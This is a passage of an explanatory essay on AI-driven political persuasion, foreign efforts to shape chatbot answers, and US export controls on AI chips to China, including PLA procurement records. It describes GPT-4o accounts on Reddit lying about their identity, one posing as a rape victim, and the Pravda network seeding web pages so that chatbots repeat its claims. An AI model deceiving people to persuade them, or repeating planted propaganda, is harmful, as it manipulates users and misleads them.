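| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, this fell to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. In the British study of 19 models, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate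 fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to concentrate on facts, according to a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson.

AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound predict larger ones. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

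Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

Researchers pay participants to read every message, but a propagandist has to find willing readers. In the 2026 American midterm campaign, one Democratic firm sent over 3 million AI-assisted text messages and started about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. If each voter who replied had the full laboratory conversation and moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone targeted would be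 about 0.2 points, falling to about 0.03 ten months later.

This also explains why AI has not made persuasion much cheaper. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people.

Competing messages also make AI persuasion less effective. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in experiments before recent elections, chatbots shifted supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris, but shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. One likely reason is that Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little.

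Distrust may have limited the effect of AI advertising. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, more than 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. One voter told KPBS that an AI advertisement showed him the campaign did not care about what it was doing. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what effective Republican advertising would produce. This is weak evidence about foreign propaganda, since many things decide an election and advertisements differ from conversations.

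An experiment on Reddit suggests otherwise. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o argue with users of the forum r/ChangeMyView, and its accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, according to Linch. The accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. People go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the researchers did not have to win anyone's attention, but a foreign agency could exploit similar forums.

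### Shaping what chatbots say

A state that can influence a popular chatbot does not have to find an audience, because users bring their questions to the chatbot. China exerts this influence directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to avoid or reframe subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre promotes American AI, so its choice of questions deserves some scrutiny, but anyone can check that the models refuse questions about Tiananmen.

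A state can also influence models it does not control. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so material that appears on enough pages may affect what a model learns. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, and if only a few pages discuss an obscure claim, the search may return the propagandist's pages. This can happen as soon as a search engine finds them.

The Russian network known as Pravda or Portal Kombat may be trying both. It republishes pro-Kremlin material on many sites with few human readers, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated its output at over 3 million articles a year. Sadowski and Wahlstrom mention that it briefly promoted narratives about a Russian drone incursion into Poland.

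How much the network affects chatbots is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Later that year Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, examined 416 answers from four chatbots. Of these, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network, mostly in reply to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. NewsGuard built its questions, some of them leading, around the network's own stories, which would produce a higher rate. Both results are consistent with the network supplying answers when little else is available, without changing what chatbots say in general. Developers can exclude its sites from searches, but they have to keep finding new ones.

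*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to measuring how a slanted chatbot affects its users. The study split 3,160 people into three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

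This is reassuring about covert persuasion on a familiar issue, but less so about events users know nothing about, where the chatbot's answer may be the only one they hear. A one-point shift could also matter in a very close election if a chatbot had enough users.

### Defences

Investigators usually catch these campaigns by how the accounts behave rather than how the posts are written. OpenAI traced the attacks on Takaichi through rare hashtags and accounts created within days of each other. Writing style is easy to disguise, and several operators asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which readers associate with AI. AI companies can ban users, but the Chinese operators said they had used open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them.

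Social media companies can still remove the accounts. Platforms deleted nearly 200 of those attacking Takaichi within days, by the operators' own count. But enforcement varies widely. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts in the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, while researchers said X had done very little. Lawfare reports that detection has become harder as platforms have cut the teams responsible for it. Overload also emails its fakes to fact-checkers, apparently hoping they will spread the material by debunking it.

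Labels on AI-generated messages offer little protection against a foreign state, which has no reason to label its own material. Hackenburg and colleagues add that earlier research did not find labelled AI messages less persuasive. Education may protect people better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit from a brief lesson.

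The US government has dismantled much of its own work on foreign propaganda. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked such propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate expire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025, saying that this kind of work had censored Americans. Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force that February, and in August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to the intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence. The public now relies more on companies such as OpenAI and Google for information about these campaigns, and the companies choose what to disclose.

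### Would denying China chips help?

Mass-producing text takes very little computing power. Suppose that two H100s running a model with 70 billion weights produce 500 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If each of the Chinese unit's 50,000 posts took 100 tokens, the two chips could write them in under three hours. If the AI wrote as much per conversation as it did in Hackenburg's experiments, a million conversations would need roughly 2.5 billion tokens. Sixteen chips, the number the PLA laboratory requested, could produce that in about a week. Olson estimates that a moderately funded campaign could run persuasive bots for a few weeks on about $50,000 of computing. Generating video takes more computing power, but far less than training a frontier model.

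The experiments suggest that propagandists do not need the newest models, so denying them chips may not help. Those run before the 2024 and 2025 elections tested a DeepSeek model as well as GPT-4o. In the British study of 19 models, extra training for persuasion mattered more than a model's size. Chinese operators have also used ChatGPT through connections that hid their location.

Chips matter more for chatbots that serve foreign users, because a Chinese company needs a lot of computing power to answer hundreds of millions of people. Export controls could limit such a service and Beijing's influence over what those users read. They would not stop a foreign ministry or company from running an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, with the censorship built in. That gives Huang and Sacks a further reason to want American systems adopted abroad. Users can retrain such a model, however,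 as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions about Tiananmen.

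## What do the chip rules restrict?

A propaganda unit can manage with two H100s, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. The effect of a chip rule therefore depends mostly on where BIS sets the limits. BIS has revised them almost every year since 2022, and Nvidia has twice responded by making chips for China that fell just below them.

### October 2022: processing and connection speed

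Under the first rule, an exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by their bit length. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, which BIS included because slow links between chips slow down training. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a processing score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s.

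A chip escaped the rule if it failed just one of the tests, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links between chips. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s links, and the H800 was an H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. The H800 still had more than three times the processing power of the A100, which BIS had just banned. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and partly made up for the slow links by setting aside some of each chip's processing units to manage the traffic.

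The 2022 rule also covered American machines bound for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, and suppliers needed one to send chips to large Chinese supercomputers.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test, and since then the controls have rested on total processing performance (TPP):

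TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it works half as fast, but the formula multiplies by 16 instead of 8, so the TPP is the same.

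BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. An exporter to China needed a licence for a data-centre chip in any of these ranges:

| Control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
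| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Under the lighter control, an exporter could notify BIS in advance and ship the chips if BIS did not object.

The density threshold keeps chipmakers from avoiding the strict control by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, well under 4,800, and a buyer could link four of them to get most of an H100's performance. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so the strict control would apply.

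The next table compares Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Huawei figures are approximate.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
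| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 at 16 bits | 12,032 | 9 | 780 | 3,200 |

The A800 and H800 were now under the strict control. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, whose TPP is just under 2,400 and density just under 3.2. Nvidia got the density that low by keeping the H100's full-sized piece of silicon and switching off most of its computing ability, so each H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but has 15% of the processing power. Nvidia also switched off some of the computing ability of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, reducing its TPP from 5,285 to 4,707 for a Chinese version.

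### Why the government banned the H20 anyway

TPP measures arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model is often limited by how fast it can read memory. To produce each token, the hardware has to read almost all of the model's weights. The DeepSeek model that the PLA laboratory wanted takes up 140 gigabytes, which two H20s can read in about 17.5 milliseconds and two H100s in about 21. For a single conversation, the H20s could produce up to 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100s, despite having less than a sixth of the processing power. H100s do better with many users at once, because they have the processing power to answer a batch of people for each reading of the weights.

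In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip with the same memory or connection speed. The published limits did not change. In July the government reversed the decision, and in August it settled on taking 15% of the proceeds from the sales.

The H20's low TPP also affects the argument for selling it. Huawei's 910C has about five times as much processing power, so the H20 could compete with it for running models but much less for training them.

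### December 2024: memory and chipmaking tools

The controls on high-bandwidth memory apply to any stack that transfers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. A typical stack of the H100's generation transfers about 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. Every type in production at the time exceeded the limit. The memory matters to Huawei because each 910C needs eight stacks.

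In *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, Squire Patton Boggs says the rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and wrote two more foreign direct product rules, which extended American export controls to some chipmaking machines that foreign companies build abroad. It exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

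Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, without naming China as the target. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's best immersion machines, which print with deep-ultraviolet light through water. A year later it added two older models. Chinese factories can use immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments make their own licensing decisions, so the United States can tighten these controls only by persuading them or by applying its own rules to companies in allied countries.

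### January 2025: three tiers of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule, or BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. The top tier was about eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. BIS would have presumed in favour of licences for exports to them, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS would have presumed against licences for exports to them.

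Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier. Each would have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. Small buyers could have ordered up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting against the quota. Large cloud companies could have got permission to build more if they kept most of their computing power in top-tier countries. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

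BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American allies.

The decision also created a gap in the controls on China. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. This is probably the gap that Feith described to the Senate. In 2026 BIS issued guidance stating that sending the chips to such subsidiaries required a licence.

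### January 2026: the H200

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The TPP limit is more than four times 4,800, the level at which the strict control begins.

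A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip that Nvidia designed to fit these limits, as it designed the H800 and H20 to fit earlier ones, would not qualify.

The exporter also has to certify several things:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The total TPP of the product shipped to China will be at most 50% of the total shipped to American customers. If Americans have bought a million units, China can have up to 500,000.
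- No military, intelligence or weapons-building user will receive the chips or rent time on them.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The exporter must list any customers in China, Russia and several other countries who will use the chips remotely. BIS must still rely largely on the Chinese buyer's own checks, because the American laboratory examines the chips only before export.

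The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny licences for direct shipments from there to China, so the H200s have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% tariff. The same presumption applies to sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Malaysia, even though American inspectors would find it easier to visit them in Malaysia.

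### November 2026: rented computing power

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricted remote access to chips in other countries.

A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would also exceed it.

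BIS adds up the computing power that a data centre provides to all such companies. If a data centre in Malaysia has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the total of 800 puts it over the limit, although neither customer exceeds the limit alone. BIS also counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and work as one system, even if only a digital connection joins them. Moving 400 of the 800 chips to a linked site would therefore not bring the total under the limit. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, but combining them for one training run could make the sites count as linked.

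BIS restrictions cover a customer from a third country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A chip seller therefore has to know something about its customers' customers.

The seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a breach unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This reverses the usual effect of the "knowledge" standard.

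If a data centre takes on large Chinese customers after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a separate licence for it.

Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* lists fines, criminal charges and a place on a trade blacklist as possible penalties. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Mint that the change would be "pretty big" even with half-hearted enforcement.

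The rules exempt data centres that serve Chinese companies only with commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show each user. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a system that generates any new text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model.

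The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts only American companies whose suppliers report monthly. BIS can add other countries, and says governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, with an exception for approved companies.

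Chinese companies also find it harder to get their own chip designs made abroad. Chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has removed some of the ways to do so when the designer is based in China or one of the five added countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers will also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

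### How low is the limit?

An H100 has about 3.2 times the processing power of an A100, so 758 H100s would take about 2.7 years to repeat GPT-4's training run, by which time the model would be far out of date. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model at any one data centre without a licence.

The limit still allows enough chips for many other purposes, and is 47 times the number of H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted. Separate rules forbid supplying chips to military users, but a data centre can easily miss a military customer who hides behind an ordinary company. The new control is much better suited to denying chips generally than to keeping them from the PLA.

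The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent them, unless another restriction applies to it.

### Is renting out computing power an export?

BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover rented computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over rented computing. WilmerHale infers that officials thought they needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

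The November 2026 rule tries to avoid the problem by controlling the chips instead of the service. BIS plainly has power over chips it can still stop at the border, and it can attach conditions on their later use to the sale. Its power over chips already installed abroad is less clear. BIS calls it a transfer when a Malaysian company rents installed chips to a new customer, even if the chips stay in the same building. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift.

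BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. That year's rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that the phrase always covered chips that such a company bought, as well as chips of which it was the main user because it rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and the companies have a good argument. They can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and BIS's support for a bill that would have been partly unnecessary if BIS already had power over such renting.

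The government itself was divided. BIS's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council ordered the rule and also wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### The affiliates rule after 9 November

The rule that extended the Entity List to half-owned subsidiaries is still suspended. The first suspension ended on 9 November 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued it to 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its own October 2025 controls ends on the same date. BIS has not repealed the rule, so it will apply again after that date unless BIS acts.

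The return of the affiliates rule would matter less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because BIS already requires a licence to send those chips to any company with a Chinese parent, whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. The rule would mainly restrict ordinary parts, software and machines that listed companies now obtain through subsidiaries.

### The dangers BIS has named

BIS has justified each rule on grounds of national security, but it has not always named the same dangers.

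| Rule | Dangers and aims in BIS's explanation |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, faster military planning and decisions, autonomous weapons, surveillance of citizens |
| October 2023 | Faster military planning and decisions, electronic warfare, signals intelligence, surveillance by facial recognition |
| December 2024 | Advanced weapons, and AI and advanced computing with military uses |
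| January 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking, mass surveillance |
| January 2026 | No specific danger, but a need to keep American leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, disinformation |

The early rules were mostly about weapons and military command, which depend on the Chinese army having the chips. Hacking and disinformation became more prominent as models improved. Surveillance of Chinese citizens, one of the main complaints in 2022, is missing from the list that opens the November 2026 rule.

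Between January and November 2026, BIS also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", because an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* told agencies to use the new term. Only the wording changed. BIS now calls the H100, a chip from 2022, an "advanced SI semiconductor", but it does not mean that anyone has built a system that far outpaces people.

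The limit of 12,000,000 TPP could keep a Chinese developer from training a model that is much better at hacking or weapons research, but it will do little against disinformation, which needs few chips. The rules also exempt recommender systems, which could matter more for propaganda than generated text because they determine what an app's users see. BIS says that recommenders do not pose the same threat, though Beijing thought its own algorithms important enough to restrict their export in 2020.

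## Do chips sold to Chinese companies reach the military?

Some probably do, though in small numbers by the standards of the AI industry. Chinese military units often ask dealers for American chips, but public records seldom show whether the chips arrived. The PLA also uses models that Chinese companies train on American chips, so it can benefit without owning any. Export controls affect this use of models quite differently from chip purchases.

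### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

Chinese strategists divide their country's military modernisation into three phases. Mechanization gave the PLA modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization linked them with sensors and networks. The third phase, intelligentization, means building AI into weapons, command, targeting and logistics. RAND (2026) describes it as a priority for China's top leaders. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) explains that the aim is to control the flow and quality of information in a war while denying the enemy that control.

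Bresnick adds that the PLA has its own reason to want AI. It last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers are inexperienced, and Chinese strategists doubt that its chain of command could keep up with a fast-moving conflict. Software that processes sensor reports and suggests what to do might make up for these weaknesses.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology. President Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and since 2017 he has chaired a commission that oversees it. It encourages companies, universities and defence contractors to share technology, staff and laboratories. Beijing would not need this policy if the civilian and military realms were already one, so Sullivan's claim that China has no meaningful separation between them goes further than the policy does. But the PLA doesn't need fusion to get civilian AI, because it can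 buy it, as the Pentagon bought Claude. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

### Requests for chips

McFaul and Bresnick have read thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years, and found hundreds in which buyers sought advanced American hardware. One laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s was modelling radar and heat signatures, work that can help a missile find an aircraft or help an aircraft hide. In July 2025 another buyer wanted a server with Nvidia's H20s for simulations. A year earlier, a PLA unit tried to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have A100s or the older V100s.

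The largest count comes from WireScreen, the corporate-data firm that employs Costello. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the firm's review found about 500 cases of military units seeking Nvidia products.

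Some buyers wanted the chips for work other than AI. In January 2024 a unit of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's hacking branch, asked for A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Hashcat takes a stolen file of scrambled passwords, scrambles guesses in the same way and looks for matches. A graphics chip can try a huge number of guesses each second. Other buyers worked on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions.

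The 374 suppliers in WireScreen's records range from large public companies to shells with one employee, and some switched from trading food to selling AI chips in a single day. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, which made the purchases look domestic. Instead of buying hardware, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent time on chips in a Chinese data centre. Those chips are already in China, so BIS has no shipment to stop.

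Universities are another possible channel. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The military connection in its examples is often weak. For example, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS is concerned because the university has supplied an institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships.

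Legal sales could matter more. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200's generation in its third quarter, which ended in October 2026, and has since stopped shipping them. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Thubron cites a Bloomberg review that found at least seven universities that support China's armed forces or defence industry had sought access to H200s. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, are on the Entity List and wanted to rent access. The licence terms rule out military renters, but BIS has little way of checking who logs in to a data centre in China.

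### What a tender proves

A tender shows that a military unit wanted chips, and an award shows that a dealer agreed to supply them. Neither proves that the chips arrived, let alone that they improved a weapon. Thubron cautions that WireScreen's findings do not prove that every attempted purchase succeeded. Some tenders also allow any chip that matches an Nvidia product's specifications, so a Huawei chip might have filled the order.

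A record that names an A100 or A800 is not always evidence of a failed embargo. The A100 was on sale for more than two years before the controls began, and WireScreen's 70 records for the A800 come from the year or so in which Nvidia could sell it to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, which suggest that the controls made buying harder.

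Costello nevertheless says the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology equips the Chinese military. He is probably right that some of it reached the military, because it is hard to believe that every dealer who won an award over seven years failed to deliver. The quantity is much less certain. If each of the 500 requests for Nvidia products had produced one server with eight chips, the PLA would have received 4,000 chips in seven years, well under 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in the median smuggling estimate that Feith cites.

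The true figure could be higher, because the PLA does not advertise its most secret purchases. A few public contracts are also much larger than the rest. The National University of Defense Technology awarded one worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. That is about $116,000 per server, less than half the usual price of a server with eight H100s, so most of the servers probably held older or fewer chips.

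In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion about the PLA's intentions. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) accuses China of trying to evade the controls to get the chips that its intelligentization drive needs. However, according to the Syrian news agency SANA, the commission relied on CSET's April study for its finding that the PLA is seeking Nvidia chips, so this is not separate evidence. The commission also described the gap in computing power between the two countries as "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls", but this refers to China as a whole, not just its military. According to SANA's summary, Chinese researchers also consider a lack of realistic, varied data an obstacle to teaching uncrewed systems to recognise objects, which chips would not fix, and hope to learn from Russia's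 drones in Ukraine.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that it does not need them. On 1 December he told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson told the news site The Wire China that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Nvidia also says that a few dozen second-hand chips could not power advanced military AI.

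Huang is partly right that China's military can't rely on American chips. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and militaries have reason to avoid a command network whose spare parts an enemy could cut off. The risk is smaller for a research laboratory, where losing a server would only interrupt work. Armies at war also use whatever they can get, as Russia did when it put Nvidia modules in the Molniya drone.

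Nvidia's point about domestic chips is stronger for small orders than for large ones. Sixteen H100s have about the same rated processing power as 21 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and a government could surely find 21 Ascends for a weapons laboratory. The laboratory probably asked for Nvidia's chips because its researchers' code already ran on CUDA. If Nvidia is right that the PLA has enough chips for every purpose, selling it American ones makes little difference. But Nvidia hasn't shown that the PLA would gain nothing from better models, which require far more chips than any laboratory has.

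The claim about a few dozen second-hand chips is the weakest, because many military uses need no more than that.

### How much computing each use needs

The table compares some uses with the limit, equivalent to about 758 H100s, that BIS set in November 2026 on renting computing power abroad to Chinese companies.

| Use | Chips | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding one drone to its target | One small module with under a tenth of an H100's speed | About 0.01% |
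| Cracking passwords | One server with eight chips | 1% |
| The PLA laboratory's signature modelling | 16 H100s | 2% |
| An AI assistant for 100,000 staff | About 230 H100s | 30% |
| Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 | 2,048 H800s for about two months | 2.7 times |
| A training run of 10^27 operations | At least 200,000 chips | Over 260 times |

Sixteen H100s, with a TPP of 15,832 each, total 253,312, or 2.1% of the 12,000,000 allowed. If the laboratory rented them in Malaysia through a civilian company, its share of the data centre's limit would be too small to attract attention. The figure for the assistant assumes that each member of staff receives 50,000 tokens a day and two H100s produce 500 tokens a second. Busy hours would require more chips.

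Sixteen chips are also enough to adapt a finished model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so retraining a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, about the length of several hundred books, takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their peak speed would finish in a little over two hours. They would take about 20 years to repeat the training of V3, which took some 2.8 million chip-hours.

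Bresnick similarly thinks that fusing data from many sensors, running and training large language models, and supporting commanders' decisions require advanced chips, but that much computer vision does not. He therefore expects strict controls to hamper the PLA without crippling its AI plans, and calls them a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

### Models the PLA can borrow

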